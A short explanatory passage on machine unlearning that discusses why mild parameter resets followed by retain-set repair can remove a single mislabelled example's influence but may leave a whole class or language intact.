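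The order in which resets remove information also affects which deletion requests they suit. A single mislabelled photograph has little support from the rest of the data, so a mild reset may remove its influence, and repair on the retain set will not teach the wrong label again. A whole class or language is more likely to survive a mild reset because its thousands of examples reinforce one another. It also shares many features with the retained data, and repair will strengthen those features.
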